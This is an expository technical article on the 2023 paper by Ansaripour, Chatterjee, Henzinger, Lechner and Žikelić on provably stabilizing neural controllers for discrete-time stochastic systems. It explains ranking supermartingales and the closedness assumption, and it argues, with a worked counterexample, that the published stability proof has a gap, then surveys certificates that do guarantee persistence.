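# Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems: the 2023 Paper by Ansaripour, Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić

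## Stability under random disturbances and the 2022 method

A controller is a rule that chooses a machine's next action based on its current state, such as how much torque a motor applies. In control theory, a system is stable if it reaches a desired region from any starting state and then remains there. Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to act as a controller by rewarding good behavior over many trials, but a high average reward in those trials doesn't guarantee good behavior in others. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) aims to provide a proof of stability. Its method trains a controller together with a second network, whose checkable properties are meant to show that a randomly disturbed system ends up in a chosen region and stays there with probability 1.

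Matin Ansaripour of Sharif University of Technology wrote the paper with Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Đorđe Žikelić of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and Mathias Lechner of MIT. It appeared in October 2023 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification. The other four had already published a method for the same problem at the AAAI conference in 2022. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) assumed that the system cannot leave the region where it is meant to stabilize once it is inside. The 2023 paper aims to drop that assumption.

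Lechner and Žikelić were joint first authors of the 2022 paper. Lechner was at ISTA at the time and had moved to MIT by the time of the 2023 paper. His doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), is about proving properties of other kinds of neural network and lists the stability paper as loosely connected work outside the thesis.

### The system and what stability means

Both papers study systems that move in discrete time steps. At step t the system has a state x_t, which is a list of numbers. The controller π, also called the policy, turns the state into an action. A disturbance ω_t, a fresh draw from a fixed probability distribution, enters as well, and a function f gives the next state:

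x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t), ω_t)

The standard example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. Its state consists of the angle x₁ from the vertical and the angular velocity x₂. With the constants that Lechner and colleagues used, and a prime marking the value one step later, the equations come to

x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + 0.75 sin x₁ + 8u + 0.002ω₁

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.05x₂′ + 0.005ω₂

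Here u is the controller's torque, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. The sine term is gravity, which tips a leaning rod further over. The two components of the disturbance, ω₁ and ω₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and values near 0 are the most likely.

Because of the disturbance, no controller can hold the rod at exactly zero. The papers therefore define stability with respect to a stabilizing region X_s, a set of acceptable states with some width. The region is almost-surely asymptotically stable if, from every starting state, the distance between x_t and X_s tends to 0 with probability 1 ("almost surely"). A set is closed under the system's dynamics if every state in it leads to a state in it, whatever value the disturbance takes. If X_s is closed, the system stays there once it arrives, so X_s is stable if the system reaches it with probability 1 from every starting state.

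### From Lyapunov functions to ranking supermartingales

For systems without disturbances, the classical tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function. It assigns each state a nonnegative number, similar to an energy, that decreases at every step until the system reaches the desired region. With such a function, one can prove convergence without simulating trajectories.

Random disturbances spoil this, since an unlucky draw can push the number up. The natural repair is to ask that it fall on average. Earlier stochastic versions of Lyapunov functions did so, but they also required the function to equal exactly 0 throughout X_s, which is awkward to demand of a neural network. Lechner and colleagues instead borrowed the ranking supermartingale (RSM) from computer science, where Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan had introduced it in 2013 to prove that programs with random choices eventually halt.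 An RSM for X_s is a continuous function V from states to numbers such that, for some fixed ε > 0,

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x, and
- E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside X_s,

where E is the average over the disturbance. The value inside X_s can be anything nonnegative.

Why does this force arrival? Let T be the first time at which the system is in X_s, and follow V along the trajectory, freezing it at time T. At each step the average value falls by at least ε times the probability that the system has yet to arrive. After i steps, then, the average is at most

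V(x₀) − ε · [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > i−1)].

It can never drop below 0, because V is nonnegative. So the sum in brackets never exceeds V(x₀)/ε, however large i becomes. A sum of infinitely many probabilities can only stay finite if they shrink to 0, so the chance of never arriving is 0. The full sum also equals the expected value of T, so the expected arrival time is at most V(x₀)/ε. If V(x₀) = 10 and ε = 0.1, the system needs at most 100 steps on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt), which is 10% for t = 1,000.

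The paper adds a bound that decays exponentially in t for systems whose state moves by at most c per step. The proof needs a limit on how much V can change per step, so c must be multiplied by a constant that converts changes of state into changes of V, a correction the first two bounds don't need.

### How the 2022 verifier checks a candidate

An RSM is useful only if someone can find one and confirm the second condition at infinitely many states. Lechner and colleagues take the controller as fixed and train a network V to satisfy the condition approximately. A verifier then either confirms that V satisfies it or returns the states where it fails, and training resumes with extra samples at those states. The proof depends only on the verifier, so the training can be imprecise. Lechner and colleagues also sketch how to train the controller at the same time. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues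 later tried this in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (2022), still assuming a closed region.

The verifier first lays a grid over the states outside X_s, fine enough that each of them lies within a distance τ, the mesh, of some grid point. It then tests a stricter inequality at the grid points alone:

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit change of input. The user supplies L_f for the dynamics. The method computes L_V from the weights of the network V and, if the controller is also a network, computes L_π from the controller's weights.

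The margin τK ensures that V also falls at states between grid points. Let x be any state outside X_s, and consider a grid point within τ of it. Moving from the grid point to x changes the controller's action by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together change by at most (1 + L_π)τ. For any given disturbance, the next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)τ. V at x itself may be lower than at the grid point by up to L_V·τ. These two bounds on the change in V sum to τK, so if V falls by more than τK at the grid point, it also falls at x. Because there are finitely many grid points, the smallest excess over τK among them can serve as the ε of the definition. V can also be made nonnegative, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, and adding a constant to V raises that minimum to 0 without changing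 the differences between its values.

For example, if L_V = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 1, then K = 8, and a mesh of 0.01 requires an average fall of more than 0.08 at every grid point. A finer mesh lowers this threshold but adds computation. Halving τ quadruples the number of grid points in two dimensions and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten. The authors acknowledge this exponential growth as the method's main limit.

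### Bounding the average of a network

To check the inequality, the verifier still needs a bound on the average of V at the next state. There is no known formula for the average of a neural network over a random input, and sampling would give only a statistical estimate, which is too weak for a proof. The verifier instead splits the space of disturbances into small cells. For each cell, it uses interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper bounds layer by layer through the network, which gives an upper bound on V at the next state for any disturbance in that cell. It then multiplies each cell's upper bound by the cell's probability and adds the results to get a guaranteed upper bound on the average.

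However, the paper's formula weights each ceiling by the volume of the largest cell. With equal cells, this is correct when each component of the disturbance is uniform between 0 and 1, because a cell's volume then equals its probability. In general, the two differ. The pendulum's two disturbances fill a square of area 4, so the weights would add up to 4 instead of 1, and the bound would be far too high to pass the test. A bound that is too low is more dangerous, because the test could then approve a false certificate. For a disturbance uniform between 0 and 0.1, a single cell covering the whole range has volume 0.1 and probability 1, so the formula returns a tenth of the true ceiling.

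Lechner and colleagues apply the probability integral transform to unbounded disturbances, which replaces each draw by its cumulative probability and so makes it uniform on [0,1]. The same step, or simply weighting each cell by its probability, corrects the bounded case. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) repeat the volume formula in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* and say that bounded disturbances need no adjustment. The 2023 stability paper also repeats the formula. The error is probably only in the write-up. When Lechner and colleagues compared their bound with averages over 1,000 sampled next states, at 100 random pendulum states, it converged to the sampled average as the cells shrank, which could not have happened if the weights had added up to 4.

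### Results

The experiments covered the pendulum and a two-dimensional system that is linear apart from the clipping of the action. In both, the state space was the set of states with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the region X_s was the smaller set with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 units and V had one. The verifier found a valid RSM each time:

| System | Training–checking rounds | Mesh τ | Total time |
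|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 4 | 0.002 | 559 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.01 | 176 s |

These times are from the better of two runs per system, one with and one without an option that subdivides only the grid cells where the test fails. The option cut the pendulum's time from 2,020 seconds to 176 but raised the 2D system's from 559 to 3,007, and the authors drew no general conclusion. With or without this option, the method handled networks of realistic width within an hour on one consumer graphics card, for systems with two state variables.

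### The assumption that the region is closed

The 2022 method proves that the system reaches X_s but assumes that it stays there. Its theorem requires X_s to be closed, meaning that the system cannot leave once inside, so only reaching X_s has to be proved. The algorithm does not check this condition. The authors call the assumption "a reasonable and a realistic choice", arguing that systems tend to move only weakly near their stable points and that work on undisturbed systems assumes much the same. Lechner's talk slides, *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, list closedness first among the assumptions and define the task only as reaching X_s with probability 1.

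Without the assumption, a system can have an RSM and still never settle. For example, a system might alternate forever between a state a inside X_s and a state b outside it. If V(a) = 0 and V(b) = 1, then V falls by 1 in the step from b to a, so it meets both conditions with ε = 1. The system always reaches X_s within one step, but it leaves again on the next.

Ansaripour and colleagues object that a disturbed pendulum may well violate closedness, because assuming that an upright rod stays upright presupposes the controller one is trying to find. The 2022 benchmark, at least as printed, supports this objection. If the rod is at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0, a corner of the diamond-shaped region X_s, and its next angular velocity is v, then its next angle is 0.2 + 0.05v + 0.005ω₂. The sum |x₁′| + |x₂′| is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.95|v| + 0.005ω₂. Whenever ω₂ is positive, which happens half the time,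 the state leaves X_s whatever the torque. The 2D system fails at the same corner for a similar reason. The verified RSMs therefore establish that both systems reach their regions, but the theorem doesn't then guarantee stability, because it assumes the regions are closed.

Whether a region is closed depends partly on its shape. On the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are both at most 0.2, a controller that steers the pendulum's angular velocity toward −0.75x₁ does keep the state inside under every disturbance. Closedness also depends on the controller and the disturbance, so it has to be checked for each combination of region, controller and disturbance.

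Ansaripour et al. also argue that dropping the assumption is a larger step than it looks. Reaching a region is a reachability property, which a finite stretch of the system's history can confirm. Reaching it and staying from some time on is a persistence property, which no finite stretch can confirm or refute, because the system may always leave or return later. Reachability is on the first level of the Borel hierarchy and persistence is on the second. The hierarchy ranks sets by how many layers of infinite unions and intersections it takes to build them. For systems without randomness, a single repeated computation finds the states from which a system reaches a target, whereas persistence requires one such computation nested inside another. Some persistence problems may still be easy, and the difference disappears if the region is closed. In general, though, a certificate that constrains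 V only outside X_s cannot be enough, so the 2023 certificate adds a condition that also applies in part of X_s.

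## The 2023 certificate, its proof and a counterexample

*Learning Control Policies for Region Stabilization in Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 paper, introduced the new certificate under the name stabilizing ranking supermartingale (sRSM). Its definition uses the maximal step size Δ, which is the furthest the state can move in one time step under any controller and any disturbance. If L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V, then V can change by at most L_VΔ per step. The function V is an sRSM for X_s if there are positive numbers ε, M and δ such that

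- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x with V(x) ≥ M, and
- V(x) ≥ M + L_VΔ + δ for every state x outside X_s.

The states with V(x) ≤ M form an inner set S. By the third condition, S lies inside X_s, with a band of states between S and the edge of X_s. The second condition requires V to fall on average both in this band and everywhere outside X_s, whereas the 2022 certificate required this only outside X_s. V may rise on average from states where it is below M. Some such exemption is unavoidable on a closed and bounded state space, because V has a minimum there and cannot fall further from it.

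The third condition also sets the width of the band. One step from S can raise V to at most M + L_VΔ, which is δ below the lowest value V may take outside X_s. The system therefore cannot leave X_s in one step from S. It must first pass through the band, where V decreases on average.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that X_s is almost-surely asymptotically stable whenever it has an sRSM. The theorem doesn't assume that X_s is closed.

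### The published proof

The proof uses two claims. Claim 1 is that the system reaches S with probability 1 from every starting state. Its proof is the 2022 argument with S in place of X_s, and it again bounds the expected time to reach S by V(x₀)/ε.

Claim 2 is that, from any state in S, the probability of ever leaving X_s is at most

p = (M + L_VΔ) / (M + L_VΔ + δ),

which is less than 1. To prove it, Ansaripour and colleagues use a standard bound on how high a supermartingale can climb. A supermartingale is a random process Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, … whose next value is, on average, no higher than its current one. If it never goes below 0, then for any positive level λ

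P(sup Z ≥ λ) ≤ E[Z₀]/λ,

where sup Z is the highest level that the process attains or approaches. For example, suppose a process starts at 3, and freeze it if it ever gets to 4. Its average is still at most 3. The runs frozen at 4 or above contribute at least 4 times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most 3/4.

An excursion is the stretch of a trajectory between leaving S and next returning to it. V is at most M + L_VΔ when an excursion begins, because the system was in S one step earlier. V must reach at least M + L_VΔ + δ for the system to leave X_s. The value of V from the start of the excursion, frozen on the return to S, is a nonnegative supermartingale. Setting λ = M + L_VΔ + δ in the bound gives p.

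Stability then seems to follow. Each time the system leaves X_s, it returns to S with probability 1 by Claim 1, and it then leaves X_s again with probability at most p by Claim 2. The probability of N exits is therefore at most p^N, which tends to 0 as N grows. So the probability of infinitely many exits is 0, and from some time on the system stays in X_s.

Theorem 2 uses the same two claims to bound the time that the system spends outside X_s. Let Out be the total number of steps outside X_s, and let Γ be the supremum of V over X_s, meaning its highest value or the limit that its values approach. Then, according to the theorem,

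E[Out] ≤ V(x₀)/ε + (M + L_VΔ)(Γ + L_VΔ)/(δε).

The first term bounds the time before the system first reaches S. For the second, let W be the expected number of steps outside X_s after that, in the worst case. The system leaves X_s with probability at most p. When it does, V is at most Γ + L_VΔ, so the return to S takes at most (Γ + L_VΔ)/ε steps on average, and then the situation repeats. This gives

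W ≤ p · ((Γ + L_VΔ)/ε + W).

Solving for W yields the second term, because p/(1 − p) = (M + L_VΔ)/δ. This requires subtracting pW from both sides, which is valid only if W is finite. Claim 2 would ensure that W is finite, since it would make long series of exits exponentially unlikely. As in 2022, dividing the bound by t gives an upper bound on the probability of spending at least t steps outside X_s.

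### Where the proof fails

The calculation behind Claim 2 covers only one excursion from S, because it freezes V once the system returns to S. But the claim is about whether the system ever leaves X_s, and a system that has returned to S can leave S again.

The slip occurs at one inequality in the appendix. Ansaripour and colleagues correctly describe leaving X_s in terms of two times, t₁ and t₂. At t₁ the system is just outside S, at t₂ it is outside X_s, and it doesn't visit S in between. They then bound the probability that such a pair of times exists by the worst-case probability that a single excursion, starting at t₁, leaves X_s. They justify this by the Markov property, which means that the system's future depends only on its current state. The step would be valid for one particular excursion, such as the first, but t₁ can be the start of any excursion, and there may be infinitely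 many. The probability that at least one of them leaves X_s can therefore be higher than the bound, just as repeatedly throwing a die will eventually produce a six with probability 1, although each throw has only a one-in-six chance.

The bound shows that the first N excursions all stay inside X_s with probability at least (1 − p)^N, which tends to 0 as N grows, so it gives no guarantee in the long run. The supermartingale bound limits the probability that V becomes large from a given starting value, but V can rise in S, so each return to S can raise the value from which the next excursion starts.

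The rest of the proof of Theorem 1 is sound. If the chance of leaving X_s were at most p < 1 from every state in S, stability would follow, but the sRSM conditions do not guarantee this bound. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) prove a general theorem that has this implication as a special case, and one of its conditions is such a bound on the probability of return.

### A counterexample

Claim 2 and both theorems are false as stated, as the following counterexample with a single state variable shows. It does not come from a published paper, but readers can check each step by hand.

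Let the state be a number x between −6 and 6. Write clip(x, a, b) for the function that leaves x unchanged between a and b and otherwise returns the nearer of the two limits. The controller pushes the state toward 0 with the action π(x) = −0.5 · clip(x, −1, 1), and the disturbance ω is uniform between −1 and 1:

x′ = clip(x − 0.5 · clip(x, −1, 1) + ω, −6, 6)

Let actions range from −0.5 to 0.5. An action then moves the state by at most 0.5 and the disturbance moves it by at most 1, so Δ = 1.5. Take X_s to be the interval from −4 to 4, and let V(x) = |x|, which has L_V = 1. With M = 1.5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1, all three conditions hold:

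- |x| is never negative.
- If x ≥ 1.5, the controller subtracts 0.5, and even the worst disturbance leaves the next state at 0 or above. So |x′| equals x′, whose average is at most x − 0.5. (The outer clip can only lower it.) For x ≤ −1.5, the same holds by symmetry.
- Outside X_s, |x| is more than 4, and M + L_VΔ + δ = 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.

So V is an sRSM, S is the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, and p = 3/4. If Claim 2 were true, a system starting at 0 would have a probability of at least 1/4 of never leaving X_s. Since Γ = 4 and V(0) = 0, Theorem 2 would limit its expected number of steps outside X_s to 3 × 5.5/0.5 = 33.

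Now suppose that the system is somewhere in S and that the next eleven disturbances all exceed 0.9. A higher state or a larger disturbance never leads to a lower next state, so the worst case is a start at −1.5 with every disturbance equal to 0.9. The state then moves through

−0.1, 0.85, 1.325, 1.725, 2.125, 2.525, 2.925, 3.325, 3.725, 4.125, 4.525.

From every state in S, then, eleven consecutive draws above 0.9 carry the system above 4.5. Each draw exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.05, so all eleven do with probability 0.05¹¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. This probability is the same at every visit to S and doesn't depend on what happened before.

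Claim 1 is correct, so the system always returns to S. Let an attempt be the eleven steps after a visit to S, with the next attempt starting at the first visit to S after those steps. An attempt succeeds if the state exceeds 4.5 during it. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is at most (1 − 0.05¹¹)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so some attempt succeeds with probability 1. The same argument applies after each success, so with probability 1 the state exceeds 4.5 infinitely often.

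The system's distance to X_s is then more than 0.5 infinitely often, so it does not tend to 0, and X_s is not almost-surely asymptotically stable. The number of steps outside X_s is infinite with probability 1, whereas Theorem 2 gives an average of at most 33. The probability of at least ten exits is 1, whereas the published argument gives at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Eleven large draws in a row are the easiest route out of X_s to analyze, but many other sequences also take the system out, so exits are much more frequent than this lower bound suggests.

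The failure also occurs with other numbers. Widening X_s to the interval from −5 to 5 allows δ = 2 and lowers p to 3/5, but fourteen such draws then carry the system above 5.5, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Adding the assumptions that Ansaripour and colleagues make for their learning procedure doesn't prevent the failure, because the state space here is already closed and bounded and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. A small neural network can also represent the controller exactly, because clip(x, −1, 1) equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0.

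### The paper's own example

The paper's first figure shows a one-dimensional system with an sRSM. According to the caption, X_s is not closed because the system can reach any state from any other with positive probability. Ansaripour and colleagues present the system as one that the 2022 method could not handle, but the same property also casts doubt on the conclusion of Theorem 1.

Orey's theorem, which Abate and Ichtchenko restate, makes the connection precise. Suppose that from every state in a set A, the probability of reaching a set B is above some fixed positive number. Then, with probability 1, a system that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. Here A is S, which the system visits infinitely often by Claim 1, and B is a set of states at least some fixed distance outside X_s.

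The caption's property alone is slightly too weak for this, because the probability of reaching B could be positive at every state in S and still come arbitrarily close to 0. The probability has a positive lower bound on S if S is closed and bounded, the next state depends continuously on the current one, and B is open. Under those conditions, the system in the figure leaves X_s infinitely often and is a second counterexample to the theorem it illustrates.

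There appears to be no published correction. The revised preprint contains the same inequality as the original, and ISTA's publication record for the 2023 paper listed no erratum as of January 2026. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), whose authors include Henzinger and Žikelić, covers earlier stability certificates in its related-work section but does not mention the problem.

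Later accounts of the 2022 method describe it as a way to prove reachability. Žikelić's doctoral thesis, *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (2023), finished a month after the ATVA conference, presents that work in a chapter on "almost-sure reachability" and does not list the 2023 paper among its publications. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) restates the 2022 theorem as a guarantee that the system reaches its target set with probability 1. Neither description is evidence that anyone had noticed the error in the 2023 proof.

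### What the conditions do prove

Claim 1 still holds in full. From any state x₀, a system with an sRSM reaches S with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. In the counterexample, a system that starts at the edge of the state space takes at most 12 steps on average. The system also reaches X_s, because S lies inside it, and returns to S after every exit.

Whatever happened earlier, each new excursion leaves X_s with probability at most p. Its expected length is at most (M + L_VΔ)/ε steps, or 6 in the counterexample, by the same argument as in Claim 1. These bounds may be useful for a machine that runs only long enough for a few excursions, but with p = 3/4, the guaranteed chance of staying inside X_s falls to 1/16 after two excursions.

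The conditions also guarantee a minimum share of time in S. At each step from a state outside S, V falls by at least ε on average, while a step from a state in S can raise it by at most L_VΔ. Since V can never drop below 0, the total of the falls cannot exceed the total of the rises plus V(x₀). Over a long run, the expected share of steps spent in S is therefore at least

ε / (ε + L_VΔ),

up to an error that vanishes as the run gets longer. In the counterexample this is a quarter. The system keeps coming back and spends a substantial part of its time near the center, but it never settles in X_s for good.

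The paper's correctness theorem for the learning algorithm has the same gap. Its proof shows that the three sRSM conditions hold if the check succeeds, then applies Theorem 1 to conclude that X_s is stable. A successful check therefore guarantees repeated visits to S and the bounds above, but stability needs a further condition that rules out endless new exits.

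## Conditions that do guarantee staying in the region

The argument for Theorem 1 would work if X_s contained a set J that the system reaches with probability 1 from every state, and if the probability of ever leaving X_s from any state in J were at most some fixed number q below 1. The probability that the system leaves X_s infinitely often would then be 0, as in the published proof. With an sRSM, the system always reaches the inner set S, but the conditions don't limit the probability of leaving X_s from there, which is 1 in the counterexample.

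### A limit on the probability of leaving

Abate and Ichtchenko call such a set J an absorbing region. Their definition requires only the limit q, so the system may still be able to leave J. Their example is a casino that lends money. A solvent gambler bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, while a gambler in debt wins each toss with probability only (1 − ε)/2. A gambler who owes $1 can become solvent by winning the next toss, so debt is not a closed set. The probability of ever returning to solvency from there is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 2/3 for ε = 0.2. Because this probability is below 1 and every solvent gambler eventually falls into debt, with probability 1 every gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

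Their proof tracks the probability, given the current state, that the system will be outside X_s at some later time. By a standard result, with probability 1, this probability tends to 1 if the trajectory is outside X_s infinitely often and to 0 otherwise. On a trajectory that visits J infinitely often, it is at most q infinitely often, so it cannot tend to 1, and the trajectory is outside X_s only finitely often. Orey's theorem covers the trajectories that visit J only finitely often. Because the system reaches J from everywhere, these trajectories cannot be outside X_s infinitely often.

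Abate and Ichtchenko also prove the converse. If the system ends up in X_s for good from every starting state, then an absorbing region exists, for example the states in X_s from which the probability of ever leaving is at most 1/2. Any correct certificate for this property must therefore establish a limit like q, directly or indirectly. (Almost-sure stability is slightly weaker, because the distance to X_s can tend to 0 without the state ever entering X_s.)

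To prove the limit, one can look for a second function U such that

- U(x) ≥ 0 for every state x, and U(x) ≥ 1 outside X_s,
- U does not rise on average from any state in X_s, and
- U(x) ≤ q for every state x in J.

The supermartingale bound from the published proof then applies to the whole future instead of a single excursion, so the probability of leaving X_s is at most the starting value of U. Such a U exists whenever this limit holds. An sRSM nearly provides one. Dividing V by M + L_VΔ + δ gives a function that is at least 1 outside X_s, at most M/(M + L_VΔ + δ) in S, and decreasing on average between those two regions. The only obstacle to using this function as U is that it may rise on average from states where V is below M.

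### The 2016 persistence certificate

A single function can prove both that the system arrives and that it stays. In 2016, the inventors of the ranking supermartingale and a co-author published a certificate for persistence. As Ansaripour and colleagues describe it, V must be nonnegative and satisfy

- E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside X_s, and
- E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) for every state x in X_s.

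This is the 2022 certificate with a condition added inside X_s, and the proof takes only a few lines. The 2022 argument had to stop when the system reached X_s. Here V does not rise on average inside X_s either, so the falls of at least ε outside X_s can be added up over all time, which gives

ε · E[number of steps outside X_s] ≤ V(x₀).

The number of steps the system spends outside X_s has a finite average, so it is finite with probability 1. The system therefore stays in X_s from some step on. The sum already includes every later exit, so this proof needs no separate bound for each excursion.

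For example, let X_s consist of two states, a and b, and let c be a state outside it. The system always moves from c to b. From b, it moves to a or back to c with probability 1/2 each. Once at a, it stays there. X_s is not closed, because b can lead to c. With V(a) = 0, V(b) = 1, V(c) = 2 and ε = 1, both conditions hold, so a system that starts at c spends at most 2 steps outside X_s on average. The true average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

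The exact match holds in general. A theorem in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) implies that a function with these properties exists if and only if the expected number of steps outside X_s is finite from every starting state. When it is finite, this expected number can serve as V, with ε = 1.

In the counterexample, V(x) = |x| violates the condition inside X_s. At x = 0 the controller does nothing, so the next state is the disturbance, which is uniform between −1 and 1, and the expected value of |x| rises from 0 to 0.5. No other function could satisfy the conditions either, because the system does not settle.

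Ansaripour and colleagues explained why they did not use this certificate. Their verifier can confirm only a strict decrease in V because of the margin τK, which a finer grid shrinks but never removes. To check the 2016 certificate, it would have to confirm a strict decrease over the whole state space, which is impossible at the minimum of V if the state space is closed and bounded.

The objection is correct for the paper's verifier, and exempting the states where V is below M does make the certificate checkable. But the short proof requires that V never rise on average, and the exemption allows it to do so in those states.

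If a continuous V does satisfy the 2016 conditions on such a state space, the states where V is lowest must lie in X_s, because V falls on average from every state outside X_s. From a state where V is lowest, V cannot rise on average, and no lower value can offset a rise, so the next state also has the lowest value with probability 1. Once the system reaches one of these states, it therefore stays among them with probability 1. This suggests looking directly for a set that the system does not leave.

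### Checking the worst case

For bounded disturbances, one extra check on a trained sRSM is enough. It is not in the 2023 paper, but it follows from the paper's own definitions. For every state x with M ≤ V(x) ≤ M + L_VΔ, require

V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ≤ M + L_VΔ for every possible disturbance ω.

Let C be the set of states with V(x) ≤ M + L_VΔ. From a state in C where V is at least M, the check guarantees that the next state is in C. From a state where V is below M, one step can raise V by at most L_VΔ, so the next state is also in C. The system therefore stays in C once it enters. C lies inside X_s, because V is at least M + L_VΔ + δ everywhere outside X_s. By Claim 1, the system reaches S, which is part of C, with probability 1, and from then on it never leaves X_s. The expected total number of steps outside X_s is at most V(x₀)/ε, and this bound doesn't need the second term of Theorem 2.

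The verifier already computes most of what this check requires. It would take the largest of its upper bounds for the cells of disturbances instead of averaging them. To cover the states between grid points, the largest bound must be below M + L_VΔ by at least L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ. This margin is τK without the L_Vτ term, which is not needed because the right-hand side, M + L_VΔ, no longer depends on x. The check can pass at the minimum of V because it still allows V to rise from states where V is below M.

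The check succeeds in a slightly modified version of the counterexample. The dynamics, the controller and V(x) = |x| stay the same, but the disturbance lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Then Δ = 0.9, and with M = 1 the set C is the interval from −1.9 to 1.9. X_s consists of the interval from −4 to 4 and a separate one from 5 to 5.5. The sRSM conditions hold with ε = 0.5 and δ = 2.1. X_s is not closed, because from x = 5 the next state lies between 4.1 and 4.9, outside X_s. But for 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.9, the controller moves the state 0.5 toward 0 and the disturbance moves it back by at most 0.4, so the next value of |x| is at most 1.8. The check therefore succeeds, and the system settles in C from every starting state.

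In the original counterexample, C is the interval from −3 to 3. The state can move from x = 3 to 3.5, which is outside C, so the check correctly fails. This check is stricter than the one for the average because the controller has to overcome the largest disturbance at the edge of C, not just a typical one.

The separate interval in this example is artificial, but the 2022 pendulum region has a similar structure. No controller can make the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2 closed, because the rod can leave at a corner. But the diamond contains the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 0.05, |x₂| ≤ 0.11, and a controller that aims for a next angular velocity of −2.1x₁ keeps the rod inside that rectangle under every disturbance. In this case, one can drop the assumption that X_s is closed and still use a closed set inside it.

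With the extra check, the proof is essentially the 2022 theorem applied to C instead of X_s. C is closed, and V is an ordinary RSM for it because V is nonnegative and falls on average everywhere outside C. In 2022 the user had to supply a closed region, but here training finds one inside a region that need not be closed. This is a smaller theoretical step than Ansaripour and colleagues intended in 2023, but it removes the practical burden they objected to.

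Requiring a closed set rules out no system that always ends up in X_s for good, provided that the state space is bounded, that it and X_s both include their boundaries, and that the next state depends continuously on the current one. Let h(x) be the probability of ever leaving X_s from x. Under these assumptions, h has a lowest value. If the system always ends up in X_s for good, the standard result behind Abate and Ichtchenko's proof implies that h tends to 0 along the trajectory, so its lowest value is 0. From a state where h is 0, the system moves to another such state with probability 1, so these states form a closed set in X_s, up to events of probability 0. The casino example doesn't meet the assumptions because debts there have no limit.

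The check can still fail for a particular V, because C may not be closed even when closed sets exist. Training could then continue with the states where the check fails as counterexamples. Further training won't help if the disturbance can push the system out of X_s from every state with at least some fixed positive probability. By Orey's theorem, such a system keeps leaving X_s forever, so staying in X_s can be guaranteed only for a limited time.

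### Certificates for other long-run properties

Persistence is one case of a Streett condition, which names two sets of states, A and B. A trajectory satisfies the condition if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Combinations of such conditions can express all ω-regular properties, a large class of requirements on infinite trajectories. As Kura and Unno explain, a Streett supermartingale, a kind of certificate that dates from 2024, is a nonnegative function that

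- falls by at least ε on average from states in A that are not in B,
- rises by at most some constant on average from states in B, and
- does not rise on average from any other state.

If A is everything outside X_s and B is empty, these are the 2016 persistence conditions. If A is everything outside S and B is S, every sRSM satisfies them, because V falls by ε outside S and can rise by at most L_VΔ in one step from S. This proves recurrence, meaning that the system visits S infinitely often. In this classification, the 2023 certificate is therefore sound for recurrence but not for persistence.

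A type of certificate is complete for a property if every system with that property has a certificate of that type. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), Abate writes that necessary conditions are a newer and less explored subject than sufficient ones. The casino example shows why completeness is difficult. A solvent gambler falls into debt with probability 1, but the expected time until then is infinite, so no function can satisfy the 2016 conditions.

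Kura and Unno cover such cases by assigning each state a probability distribution over the number of remaining visits to A, instead of a single number. These certificates are complete, but no one has an algorithm for finding them. For practical use, they propose lists of numbers compared entry by entry, and their prototype finds such certificates for programs that Streett supermartingales cannot handle. Abate and Ichtchenko keep ordinary functions but use separate ones for reaching an absorbing region and for limiting the probability of leaving it. Their certificates are complete when there are countably many states. The method also gives valid proofs for continuous states, such as the pendulum's, but it is not known whether it is complete for them.

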